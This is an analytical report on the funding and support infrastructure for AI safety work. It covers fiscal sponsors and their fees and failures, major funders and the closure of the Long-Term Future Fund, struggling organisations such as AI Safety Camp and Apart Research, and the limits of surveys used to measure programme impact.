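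The funder then pays the sponsor. According to its *Fiscal sponsorship information*, the Bush Foundation treats the sponsor as both the applicant and the grantee, and typically asks for the signed agreement with the application. A team applying to such a funder therefore needs a sponsor before it has any money.

Ashgro's fee is typically 5% to 10% of a project's revenue, depending on the project's size, headcount and complexity. A $100,000 grant would leave $90,000 to $95,000 for the research, so applicants should include the fee in the budget they send the funder. Ashgro employs the project lead and handles accounting, legal work and tax compliance. The lead is responsible for doing the research, raising the money and choosing the team.

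Sponsors also report to their projects. Ashgro has an online portal where project leads can check how much money they have left. Code for Science & Society provides monthly financial reports with a full ledger, and an independent accounting firm audits its books every year. Convergence, which sponsors AI safety and governance projects, explains to applicants that a sponsor must also check that projects spend their money on a charitable purpose.

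A project may finish, move to another sponsor or become a separate organisation. The sponsor then has to hand over the remaining money, and staff need contracts with a new employer. Transferring the money can be slow. One Philadelphia youth group ended its contract in January 2025 and waited until May for its money, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Philly nonprofit lost $426,000 meant for small neighborhood organizations* (2026).

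### Projects inside and outside the sponsor

Ashgro generally offers Model A, or comprehensive, fiscal sponsorship. The project becomes one of the sponsor's programmes and has no separate legal existence. The sponsor owns the project's funds, employs its staff and is responsible for what they do. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* points out that calling the sponsor's charge a "fee" is slightly misleading, because the sponsor is moving money between its own accounts.

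In Model C, the project stays outside the sponsor and receives grants from it. The sponsor owns the money until it passes it on, according to Nonprofit Brief's *Who Owns the Money in a Fiscally Sponsored Project?* (2026). However, the sponsor cannot simply forward money to the project. *Fiscal Sponsor Guidelines* says it must keep "complete discretion and control" over the funds, so that each payment serves the sponsor's own charitable purpose.

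Model C suits a team that already has a company or a foreign nonprofit and can run its own payroll. Model A removes much more of the work for a lone researcher with a grant, but the sponsor becomes the researcher's new employer. Northeastern University School of Law (2025) warns that some sponsors closely oversee a project's activities and restrict how it uses its funds, while others leave more to the project.

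### What Apart's fee bought

In 2025, Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons and research fellowships, published a 12-month budget in an appeal for $954,800. Of this, $47,600 (5.0%) was for fiscal sponsorship by Ashgro, which covered accounting, legal support and the use of Ashgro's charitable status. The fee was a little over half the average of $86,400 budgeted for each of eight full-time-equivalent staff.

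Someone working two or three days a week might manage the payroll and accounts for a team of eight. But Apart would also have had to obtain charitable status and pay for outside legal advice, and its work spanned more than 50 locations. In 2026 BERI, a charity that supports research groups, advertised a post covering finance, cross-border compliance, grants, legal coordination and staffing, at $110,000 to $150,000. BERI estimated that a larger organisation would divide this work among five or six people. Apart's fee to Ashgro was 32% to 43% of that salary. This comparison makes Ashgro look like somewhat better value than it was, because the person BERI hires will serve many groups and Apart would need only part of such a person's time. However, it is hard to hire someone with all those skills part-time.

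The table shows what a project would pay at each end of Ashgro's usual range.

| Yearly income | Fee at 5% | Fee at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| $500,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| $954,800 (Apart's request) | $47,740 | $95,480 |
| $2,200,000 | $110,000 | $220,000 |

A 5% fee would cover the bottom of BERI's salary range only if a project brought in at least $2.2 million a year. At 10%, $1.1 million would be enough, so a growing project on the higher rate has good reason to renegotiate or leave. A percentage fee also falls when income does. If Apart had raised only the $238,700 it said it needed for three months, a 5% fee would have been about $11,900, while an administrator on a permanent contract would have cost the same as before.

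Apart still had to pay for its own administration. Its staff budget included people for "core operations", and it set aside another $60,000 for software, office rent and similar expenses. A sponsor takes over the legal and financial work, but the project's staff still have to handle tasks such as booking flights and collecting receipts.

### University groups and BERI

Academics have an employer to pay them, but may struggle to get unusual requests handled quickly. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) exists largely to help with this. According to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, Andrew Critch founded it in 2017 to support university groups working on existential risks, which are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

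BERI buys equipment, software and food for these groups, gives them an Uber account for travel, and hires experts to support their research. BERI's staff describe such help as difficult or impossible to get through normal university channels (elizabethcooper and sawyer, 2023, *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*). In April 2026 BERI was recruiting a part-time assistant for a robotics safety laboratory at Princeton. Most of its employees work inside the groups it supports and do not help run BERI itself (elizabethcooper, 2024, *BERI is Hiring*). In early 2024 a core staff of two served 37 university groups.

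University groups and individual academics can apply if their research fits BERI's mission, and those it selects begin as trial collaborators. The service is free to them because donors pay, so a laboratory with little money can use it as easily as a rich one. Open Philanthropy, one of the donors, recommended $70,000 so that BERI could take on more groups in 2024. BERI still has to ration its help by choosing among applicants, whereas Ashgro's income grows with each project it accepts.

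BERI surveyed 58 people from 14 university collaborations to find out whether its help makes a difference, and received 28 anonymous responses in January 2022. On average, respondents estimated that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and that another 54% would have gone ahead more slowly or with more effort on their part. That leaves about 11% that would have gone just as well. Only one respondent thought BERI had made any projects slower or harder.

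These favourable results come from a sample that favours BERI, which mainly surveyed people it had helped recently and got no reply from more than half of them. If none of the 30 non-respondents had a project that depended on BERI, the 35% would fall to about 17%, still a large share for a service that mostly handles purchases and contracts. But the survey does not distinguish large projects from small ones, so a new research team could count the same as a catered seminar.

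Respondents had few complaints. One found BERI's advice "generally 90% good" and regretted following the rest. Another had to move their operations elsewhere after leaving the organisation through which they qualified for help. Researchers may need support most when they move between institutions, but support tied to a university group does little for them then.

BERI has since started to offer fiscal sponsorship too. In 2026 it claimed on its website to have spent more than $33 million on programmes since 2017 and supported over 150 groups and projects. The spending figure is easier to check than most in this field, because BERI's *Transparency* page links to its tax filings, annual reports and several years of audited accounts. These records cannot show how much BERI's support improved the research.

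### Coaching, visas and recruitment

Some organisations also look after researchers' health. AI Safety Support has offered free health coaching, but it does not seem to have published how many people used it or whether they worked better afterwards. Privacy may be part of the reason, since few people want their employer or funder to know they needed help.

LISA planned to give its own research fellows more structured support, with a meeting every two weeks to criticise their work and a progress report every three months. It also offered residents well-being benefits and help with immigration and housing. Fox and colleagues hoped to add an employer-of-record service, in which LISA would legally employ people who work for someone else. This would be particularly useful to a small foreign organisation that wants to hire one researcher in London. Visa help is easier to assess than coaching, because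 the researcher either gets permission to work or does not.

BERI helps university groups recruit, both by advertising jobs and by employing the people who get them. Employing people directly can bring an engineer into a laboratory that has no suitable university post, although the engineer's job then depends on the charity as well as on the professor.

### When a sponsor gets into trouble

Other groups with the same sponsor fared worse than the youth group that waited four months for its money. The sponsor, the Federation of Neighborhood Centers in Philadelphia, froze payments to dozens of groups later in 2025 and closed its sponsorship programme that December. Of the 104 projects it had late that year, 34 had moved to new sponsors or become independent by early 2026, 39 had closed or were defunct, and 31 were still trying to leave or waiting for their contracts to end. An outside review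 found that 24 groups had lost more than $426,000, an average of nearly $18,000 each. Campaigners put the losses at $719,812 across 62 organisations.

The federation charged 10%, the top of Ashgro's range, but could not cover its costs. An investigator quoted in Philadelphia Magazine's *Why Are So Many Philadelphia Nonprofits Falling Apart?* (2026) said it had taken on too many groups for its systems and used project money to pay its own expenses. Some projects with empty accounts could keep spending because their cheques drew on other projects' money. In 2023, Zarinah Lomax, who ran one of the sponsored groups, noticed that her statements showed more money than she thought she had. When she asked if this was a mistake, the federation assured her that everything was fine.

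Her experience shows that the online balance a project lead sees reflects only what is in the sponsor's books, and the cash may already be gone. An independent audit gives better protection, though it arrives months after the year it covers.

Projects may also be the last to learn that their sponsor is in financial trouble. KQED reported that the San Francisco Parks Alliance, which sponsored more than 80 community groups, admitted in 2025 to misspending at least $3.8 million in restricted funds on its running costs. Mission Local (2025) reported that in its final months the Alliance alerted large donors to the crisis but not the groups whose money it held. Under Model A, a project whose sponsor is in trouble cannot simply withdraw its balance, because the money belongs to the sponsor.

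Neither sponsor worked in AI safety, but sponsors in that field face the same pressure. Fees pay for most of Ashgro's operations team, so it has a strong incentive to accept more projects and must hire quickly enough to keep up. BERI depends less on fees but more on a few individuals. In 2026 it was looking for a deputy who could run the whole organisation within one or two years.

Sponsors also take on legal risks from their donors and projects. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in 2022, its estate tried to recover gifts that FTX and its foundation had made. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed 80,000 Hours and several other projects, paid $26.8 million to settle the claims against it. BERI returned all the FTX money it had received. A lawsuit over one project's conduct would also be against its sponsor, and could use up money and staff time that the other projects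 rely on.

Effective Ventures decided to turn its projects into independent legal entities, and expected this to take one to two years. Once they are separate, trouble at one organisation need not affect the others, and each can choose a structure that suits it. An organisation the size of 80,000 Hours can afford its own accountants and lawyers, but a researcher with a one-year grant usually cannot. Such a researcher is better off asking a sponsor for its latest audit and a written deadline for returning the money.

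## Who pays, and why some of these organisations close

Ashgro can fund itself largely through fees because each project knows what it is buying. Most coordination is harder to sell. Suppose a meeting costs an organiser $10,000 and saves each of 20 research groups $1,000 of duplicated work. Together the groups save $20,000, but no single group saves enough to pay for the meeting alone, and each would prefer that the others pay. The people who gain most are often independent researchers living on savings.

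Organisers could charge the groups that have money and admit everyone else free. But many research charities depend on grants from the same funders that support the coordinating bodies, so a charge would mostly move a funder's money from one grantee to another. It would at least show which services researchers value enough to pay for. AI companies could afford a realistic price, though an organiser who relied on them might find it harder to invite their critics.

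Donors also tend to prefer funding specific projects. In 2025 Apart Research found it fairly easy to get grants for particular research projects, but much harder to get money for its general work of bringing people into the field.

### The main funders

Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million, and it planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. (Coefficient, which is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours, supplied the 2025 figure privately.)

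Coefficient's capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025. Its remit covers several kinds of global catastrophe, but most of its work now concerns AI. Its largest grantees include MATS, Constellation, BlueDot Impact, LISA, 80,000 Hours, FAR.AI's events, university groups, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. A researcher who trains at MATS, rents a desk at LISA and attends an Alignment Workshop therefore uses three services that depend partly on the same 11-person team.

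The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose best-known donor is Jaan Tallinn, is much smaller but still large for this field. SFF estimated that it would distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, according to the listing site Granted AI. In one earlier round, about $29 million went to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity, according to Longterm Wiki. These sums pay for research and policy work as well as coordination.

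Organisations that the large funders turn down can try to raise money from the public. On Manifund, a crowdfunding site, donors pledge money to a project and get it back if the project doesn't reach its minimum funding goal.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) mattered more to small projects than its budget suggests. Anyone could apply at any time without an introduction. EA Funds, which ran it from within CEA, reports more than 820 grants since 2017 totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000. Coefficient's capacity-building team gave more than four times that total in 2025.

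In August 2026 EA Funds announced that the LTFF was closing, although it still had about $3.7 million. Its managers thought their other work was more valuable, and several larger funders had entered the field since 2017. The fund's lead was also tired of legal friction. Many of the grants he most wanted to make were to individuals, companies or projects close to politics, and these took up a lot of CEA's time and exposed it to risk. The managers chose not to pass on the fund's name because they thought its record reflected their own judgement, which a new team could not inherit.

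About $2.8 million of the balance will go to existing applicants and similar projects. The remaining roughly $0.9 million will start a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and will typically make grants of less than $150,000. Its starting money would cover just over 20 grants of the LTFF's average size, so it has to raise more soon. The new fund is also part of CEA and may run into the same legal difficulties, though EA Funds says it is improving its procedures.

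Small donors have less guidance than before. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* lists the new fund but does not recommend it, because the charity has not yet evaluated it. The charity's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview Philanthropy is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund.

### Money from AI company staff

Much more money may be coming. Nan Ransohoff, whose forecast both EA Funds and 80,000 Hours cite, estimates that new wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to charitable giving across all causes. Most of it would come from Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation after Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If AI safety received 1% of Ransohoff's total, it would get $370 million to $1 billion a year. The upper figure is about what Coefficient planned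 to spend in 2026.

In August 2026 the influx of money from AI company employees was still mostly a forecast. The strongest evidence for it came from the LTFF's managers, who regularly advised new funds and had heard from other funders about how to spend billions of dollars from these employees. EA Funds thinks the field has too few organisations to absorb that much money and that now is the time to start them. If that is right, it was a mistake to let existing organisations close for lack of a few hundred thousand dollars, unless they were not worth keeping.

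### How AI Safety Support closed

AI Safety Support relied on very few donors. The EA Forum entry on the organisation lists $200,000 from SFF, $200,000 from the Future Fund and $25,000 from EA Funds. The Future Fund's money came from FTX, so the exchange's bankruptcy removed the donor behind nearly half of the recorded total.

AI Safety Support applied to the LTFF. While waiting for a decision, JJ Hepburn, who ran AI Safety Support, spoke to someone rich enough to pay for a whole year. This person hesitated mainly because the LTFF had not decided. They assumed that the LTFF had plenty of money, so it must know of some problem with AI Safety Support that they had missed.

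The reserves ran out before the LTFF reached a decision. By then Hepburn was burnt out, and he announced an indefinite pause in July 2023. He asked people not to offer money, because even with full funding he would not have wanted to be in charge the next time it ran out.

A few days later, Hepburn learned that the delay was because the LTFF was itself short of money. The LTFF would already have rejected the application if AI Safety Support had fallen below the fund's usual standard. If he had known about the shortage a few weeks earlier, he could have told the donor, who might then have helped AI Safety Support, the LTFF or both.

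One commenter thought the closure was entirely due to lack of funding, and added that people who aren't paid tend to leave. Hepburn maintained that money was only part of the cause. The two explanations overlap, because months of waiting both emptied the bank account and wore out the founder. A frank email in May might have been enough, but by July a grant would probably have come too late.

### How donors interpret a delay

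The donor's reasoning was sensible given what they believed. Suppose a donor thinks an applicant has a 50% chance of being worth funding. A fund with plenty of money settles most strong applications quickly, so after several months it might still be considering 20% of the strong ones and 50% of the weak ones. If this applicant is still waiting then, the donor's estimate that the applicant is strong should fall to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%.

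A fund that has run short of money, however, can reject weak applications at once but has to hold the strong ones until it has more. If it is still holding 80% of the strong applications and 20% of the weak ones, the same delay raises the chance that an application is strong to 80%. These percentages are invented, but they show how learning that a fund is short of money can reverse the conclusion drawn from a delay.

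The error gets worse when donors watch each other. If five donors all wait for the LTFF, each sees four others holding back and may assume that they doubt the project, although none of them has looked at it. The applicant then runs out of money, which seems to confirm that something was wrong.

Even refusals from different funders can come from the same person. AI Safety Camp's organisers reported that one evaluator had assessed the camp for both SFF and the LTFF. They had also sent Coefficient only a short application in early 2023, to replace money from FTX, because its grant programmes did not seem to fit. The lack of support from these three major funders therefore reflected one evaluator's opinion and one refusal of a brief request, though a donor might have counted it as three negative verdicts.

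Hepburn was probably right that better communication would be easier to achieve than faster decisions and would help applicants almost as much. A fund may have good reasons to keep its criticisms of an applicant private, but it can still tell all applicants that it is short of money. Arkose, which used one-to-one calls to interest experienced machine-learning professionals in safety research, closed in 2025 after a year of applying to all the major funders in its area. It received little feedback and often none, so its staff could only guess what had put the funders off.

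Lightcone Commons, a new platform run by the organisation behind LessWrong, tries to solve part of this problem. Applicants apply once, evaluators rank the projects, and each funder chooses which evaluators to trust and how much weight to give them. When several funders want to support the same project, they divide the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away, so no funder has to wait for another to commit first. The first round was due to distribute $15 million to $25 million from funders including Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also supports Coefficient. The round will include much of the LTFF's remaining money, and most of the LTFF's applications have moved to the platform with the applicants' permission.

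The platform shows how funders rely on each other, but it does not make their judgements more independent. If most of them choose the same few evaluators, an applicant whom those evaluators dislike will do badly with all of those funders. Because Oliver Habryka works on both Lightcone and the LTFF, Lightcone waived its usual 5% fee on the LTFF's money to avoid an apparent conflict of interest. One reader replied that the more important conflict is over who gets the grants, since in such a small field many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

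### AI Safety Camp's repeated appeals

AI Safety Camp had also lost money to the FTX collapse. It froze $255,000 in case the bankruptcy estate claimed it back, its operations coordinator left, and the two remaining organisers ran the ninth edition unpaid. They published several budgets for the tenth. The cheapest was $58,000, nearly all for two people's wages over four months, and would leave teams without continuous support. A fuller version with a third organiser and stipends for about 160 participants would cost $313,000.

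Donations came slowly at first. One donor gave €5,000, and five others offered $7,000 on Manifund, to be returned unless the total there reached $28,000. AI Safety Camp warned that the current edition might be its last. The organisers asked Manifund to extend the deadline by two weeks and eventually raised $65,500 there. Ellen also records $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 in small SFF grants. The total of $103,000 was almost twice the cheapest budget but only a third of the fuller one. The tenth edition ran from January to April 2025 with 32 projects.

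*Funding Case* (Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch, 2024) requested money for the eleventh edition on 23 December 2024, before the tenth had begun. This time the appeal set out what each amount would buy, as Apart Research's own appeal did a few months later.

| Appeal | Amount | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, 11th edition | $15,000 | Ten projects, without a full programme |
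| | $40,000 | 25 projects |
| | $70,000 | 35 projects and a third organiser |
| | $300,000 | 40 projects, with stipends |
| Apart Research, 2025 | $120,000 | Automated tools only, after cutting staff and all programmes |
| | $238,700 | Three months of research and events |
| | $477,400 | Work until the end of 2025 |
| | $954,800 | A full year |

The camp's $40,000 came to $1,600 per project, or about $2,400 including the roughly $21,000 left over from earlier editions that the organisers also planned to use. They could keep costs low because the camp was entirely online and each organiser was willing to accept $30,500 for running the whole edition.

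Potential donors were puzzled by the larger funders' lack of interest. Austin Chen, who made a small donation, wrote that he was "quite confused why other donors aren't excited to fund AISC". He wondered whether the quality had dropped or the organisers were simply poor fundraisers. Another donor offered money on the condition that others gave about 30 times as much. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at Apollo who had given the €5,000 a year earlier, was inclined to ignore the usual funders altogether because he thought they had repeatedly underrated the camp. He had got his own start there, so he knew the programme better than most donors but was unlikely to be neutral.

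AI Safety Camp's eleventh edition had 27 projects, slightly more than the organisers had promised for $40,000. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* lists $90,000 from SFF's 2025 round and a pledge to match up to $110,000 from other donors. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen asked for at least $20,000 for the next edition and preferably $90,000, the part of the match still unclaimed. When AI Safety Camp repeated the appeal on the EA Forum, $50,000 of the match remained, so other donors had given about $60,000.

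A matching pledge also makes one funder's money depend on other people's opinions, but it does so openly. Donors know an extra dollar will bring in another, and the organisers know what they have to do to get the matching money. But someone still has to spend weeks finding those donors. Ellen thought two of the early editions had suffered because the organisers were exhausted or short of money. She wanted enough financial stability to plan further ahead.

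### Apart Research's campaign

Apart Research had more to lose from a gap in funding because it paid eight full-time-equivalent staff all year. It had raised roughly $680,000 in the previous 12 months, and that money was due to run out in June 2025. Its monthly budget was almost $80,000, so the money needed to run AI Safety Camp's cheapest edition would have funded Apart for about three weeks.

Apart had expected another grant from the LTFF because it had done better than it promised with the last one. According to Apart's staff, theirs was the second-highest-rated application their evaluator handled, but the LTFF could not afford a grant of that size. Two years after AI Safety Support closed, the LTFF was again short of money without the applicant knowing. Apart's team admitted that it had also made mistakes, by expanding on the assumption that donations would keep rising each year and by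 spending too little time meeting funders in London and San Francisco.

The campaign closed in July 2025 with $619,921, or 65% of the target, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — Total Funding Raised*. This was enough for nearly eight months at the planned rate of spending. Apart avoided the mass redundancies that its lowest milestone would have meant, but it reorganised its staff and dropped or reduced some projects in favour of others. It told a donor that its co-founder, Esben Kran, had become chairman and interim chief executive while the board looked for a permanent replacement. Kran was also building a for-profit sister company. Apart later published another appeal, explaining how it would use extra money to expand.

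Apart's milestones were more useful to donors than a single target would have been. Someone deciding whether to give in early June could see that Apart would close its programmes if it raised only $120,000, but could run them for another three months if it raised $238,700. However, a public warning of imminent closure may work less well a second time, and staff with families may leave rather than wait for the result of another appeal.

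### The funders' side

Grantmakers cannot examine everything they receive. Coefficient's capacity-building team gave away nearly $14 million per staff member in 2025, and one call for proposals in AI safety can attract 500 projects. Reviewing that many at two days each would take one person more than four years. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, thinks a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. Without that person, he says, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. 80,000 Hours uses this argument to recruit grantmakers, but the argument is consistent with what several other funders have reported.

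The LTFF's lead argued that full-time grantmakers spend too little time building organisations or doing research to spot good ideas that others overlook, so he did not think more hours were the main answer. The LTFF therefore relied mainly on part-time evaluators with other jobs in the field. This probably improved some of its decisions, but it also made applicants wait for people whose main work was elsewhere.

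A funder can also be right to reject a project. If other grantmakers have already declined it, they may have found a real weakness. Habryka assessed AI Safety Camp for the LTFF and thought its project leads were markedly worse than in earlier years. In a comment that AI Safety Camp reproduced under its appeal, he wrote that he had considered funding just the teams he liked, but there were so few that he recommended against a grant. Another critic argued that the best applicants now went to MATS and that recent camps had produced few papers.

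Linda Linsefors, one of the camp's organisers, replied that MATS must sometimes reject good people, and the camp can take them. She also expected any expert to dislike most of the camp's projects, since it deliberately supports many approaches and experts disagree about which are promising. This is a fair defence of variety, but variety makes the camp hard to assess. A funder who dislikes most of the projects has to trust that some of the others are good, or rely on what former participants did afterwards.

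EA Funds expects most grants to early-stage projects to produce little and a few large successes to make up for the rest. A funder with this approach has to stop supporting many projects, including some with likeable founders and satisfied users. Closure can also free people to do something better. Hepburn went on to Ashgro, where other organisations pay for his work, and Linsefors left the camp's organising team because she was tired of it and wanted to do research.

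But Ellen argues that once the organisers have taken other jobs, someone would have to rebuild the camp from scratch, which would cost more than keeping it going. This is a good reason to pay for another small edition while its value is uncertain, but not to keep funding the camp indefinitely. A funder that has decided to stop could say so early and offer a final grant to cover a few months' wages, so that staff have time to hand over their mailing lists and find someone to look after their members.

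## Measuring effects by surveys and career tracking

A funder deciding whether to pay for another workshop or edition of AI Safety Camp needs to know what the earlier ones achieved. Attendance is the easiest thing to count. FAR.AI can report that nearly 200 people came to Seoul, but that doesn't show whether they learned anything. Most organisers also ask participants how satisfied they were. Fellows gave Pivotal 8.8 out of 10 for quality and 9.1 for how strongly they would recommend it. Pivotal warns that such scores are easy to game and are not the same as research impact.

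A count of new contacts more directly measures what a coordinating body is meant to achieve. Later joint work is even better evidence, because people rarely spend months on a project with someone they don't find useful. Organisers of training programmes often also track participants' careers to see how many go on to work in AI safety.

Surveys and career tracking show what happened after a programme. Funders want to know the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. Nobody can observe that second outcome, but evaluators can ask participants to guess it, make their own guess from each person's history, or compare participants with similar people who did not take part. The field has relied almost entirely on the first two methods.

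### The main funder's surveys

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, surveyed people about their careers in 2020 and 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports some results of the 2023 survey. Bergal works on the Coefficient team that funds field-building. The survey's 329 respondents included AI company employees, staff of technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. When asked to list the four most important influences on their career path, with no suggested answers, 60% listed at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

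The table shows some of the answers.

| Influence | Respondents | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Lightcone, mostly for LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| Redwood Research, mostly for its training courses | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

The three leading answers are student clubs, a careers adviser and the conferences of a broad movement, all of which mainly bring people into the field. The question was about careers, so a Google DeepMind researcher who found a co-author over lunch at Constellation would have had little reason to mention it. The survey is therefore good evidence about recruitment but poor evidence about links between established researchers. Constellation, FAR.AI and LISA do not appear among the published answers, but this hardly counts against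 them because the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, before FAR.AI's first Alignment Workshop and LISA's opening.

Bergal acknowledges that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organisations, and that people may have thought of Coefficient's grantees because Coefficient was asking. As a hypothetical example, suppose half the respondents came through such organisations and 80% of them named a funded programme, compared with 40% of the rest. The overall figure would be 60%, but 40% would be a better estimate for the field. Bergal's team tries to correct for such effects when it uses the data, but the published figure of 60% is uncorrected.

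80,000 Hours cites the result as evidence that field-building works. It leaves out Bergal's warnings and describes the respondents as people in the AI safety field, although the survey also covered work on other global catastrophes. Listing a programme as an influence is a weaker claim than saying one's career depended on it.

Open Philanthropy chose the sample for its 2020 survey more carefully. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that it mostly invited people whose careers it or its advisers expected to do a lot of good. It paid each respondent $200 for a questionnaire that took around three hours, and 217 of the 242 people it invited replied. This high response rate leaves little room for bias from missing replies, but it cannot correct for bias in the choice of whom to invite. In describing the method, Rose acknowledges that some of the advisers who suggested names worked at organisations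 the survey asked about. Open Philanthropy also gave each respondent a confidential weight for the expected value of their career, so a few highly rated people could strongly affect the weighted results.

Rose describes the results as "primarily data about success stories", because people who lost interest or were put off never entered the sample. When respondents could also credit conversations with particular people, they gave those conversations about 30% of the credit, compared with 40% for organisations, 15% for books and other writing, and 10% for groups and discussion platforms. Some of the conversations must have taken place at a conference or in a shared office, but a respondent who credits the person they talked to gives no credit to whoever organised the event. Surveys like this therefore probably undervalue organisations that mainly provide introductions.

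### Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp commissioned Arb Research to estimate how many of its participants had become safety researchers who would not have joined the field otherwise. Sam Holton, the main evaluator, surveyed people from every edition, and 24 replied, about 10% of all participants. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking.

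People with strong feelings about a programme are more likely to answer a survey about it, so Arb also looked up the careers of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Of these, 21 had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project or anything that followed from it. Arb then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers had plausibly changed direction. Arb concluded with 70% confidence that 5% to 10% of participants in future camps would become researchers because of the camp.

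Earlier research experience is reasonable evidence of what someone would have done without the camp, but it can mislead in both directions, since a newcomer may have already decided on a safety career before applying, and an experienced machine-learning researcher may have switched to safety only because of the camp. People who go into policy or company work may also never publish. The sample is small too, so even if Arb judged all eight correctly, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15% because of chance alone.

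Arb estimated the cost of each new researcher by assuming 100 participants a year and using the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000. A $60,000 camp that turned 5% of its participants into researchers would produce five, at $12,000 each.

| Share who become researchers because of the camp | Cost each, $60,000 budget | Cost each, $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
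| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | About $37,000 | About $187,000 |

Arb's summary gives a cost of $12,000 to $30,000, which combines the cheap camp's cost at the lower success rate with the expensive camp's cost at the higher one. A donor who knows the budget should use only the column for that budget. The range is $6,000 to $12,000 for the cheap camp and $30,000 to $60,000 for the expensive one. The 1.6% in the bottom row is Arb's lower estimate, which assumes that nobody who ignored the survey owed their career to the camp. It is probably too low, given what the career tracking found, but it shows how much the estimate depends on people who did not reply.

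The evaluators had ties to the camp besides the commission. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both taken part in the camp, and Yagudin co-wrote the assessment. Holton had no such connection and investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment on a draft. The assessment also uses Leech as a typical example of the respondents who called the camp pivotal. It gives their number as both four and five, so Leech, a founder of Arb, made up at least a fifth of them. To their credit, Arb and the camp disclosed these ties and published the least flattering estimate along with the others.

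Some of Arb's less prominent results are more relevant to how researchers find each other. The median respondent had been in contact with five other participants since the camp and would feel comfortable approaching five. Two respondents had started safety collaborations with people they met there, unrelated to their camp projects. These figures are only a rough guide, as they come from 24 replies, and Arb left them out of its main estimate. Arb also assumed that established researchers got no benefit after the camp ended. This may be roughly true for a programme that mostly serves newcomers, but the same assumption would make a shared office or a workshop for specialists look almost worthless.

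### BlueDot's hundred careers

80,000 Hours makes a much larger claim for BlueDot Impact, saying that it has reached more than 7,000 people and that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. It argues that even if the courses made each of these people only about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would be responsible for nearly 100 careers. The arithmetic is correct, since if 909 people would have joined anyway, a 10% increase would add 91 and bring the total to 1,000.

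The figure of 1,000 former BlueDot students in AI safety roles is hard to reconcile with the size of the field. 80,000 Hours itself puts the number of people working full-time on AI risk at "over a thousand" in 2025, based on the headcount of about 1,100. Together, the two figures would mean that about nine in ten people in the field are former BlueDot students, even though BlueDot has existed only since 2021 and many senior researchers started earlier. The headcount is probably too low, the field has grown since, and BlueDot may count jobs that the headcount excluded. If the field now has 2,500 people, BlueDot's share would be a more believable 40%. But readers cannot tell which jobs were counted as AI safety roles or how anyone determined who held them.

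BlueDot has also advertised that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, points out that BlueDot did not define these roles, give the number of graduates or explain its method. If all 7,000 people had graduated, 25% would be 1,750, far more than the 1,000 in AI safety roles. The figures may be compatible, since many people probably never finished a course and some impactful roles may be outside AI safety, but nobody can check this unless BlueDot publishes more.

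The 10% has even less support. 80,000 Hours offers it as a cautious assumption and cites no study. An effect of 1% would give about 10 careers, and an effect of 50% would give about 333. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours acknowledges complications, such as alumni who will later leave the field and the contribution of volunteers and other outside teachers, but still considers 100 a reasonable approximation. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's AI safety course, was less confident that anyone could calculate such a number. Thomas-Walters quotes him as saying that people take the course because they are already interested, so "you'll never know the counterfactual".

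### Sources of bias

Programmes choose the people most likely to succeed without them. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking*, an analysis of one round of MATS applications, compared applicants by how much AI safety work or study they had already done. In the most engaged fifth, 15.1% made it into the rankings, compared with 3.8% in the least engaged fifth. Mentors have good reason to prefer applicants who know the subject, but those applicants are also likely to find another way into the field. According to Thomas-Walters, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. She suspects that people this motivated would often have become alignment researchers anyway.

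Missing replies can change a result just as much. In one MATS survey with a 46% response rate, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. If none of the non-respondents would have given that answer, the share among everyone surveyed would be about 36%. The true share is probably between these two figures, but combining "possibly" with "probably" makes it harder to interpret.

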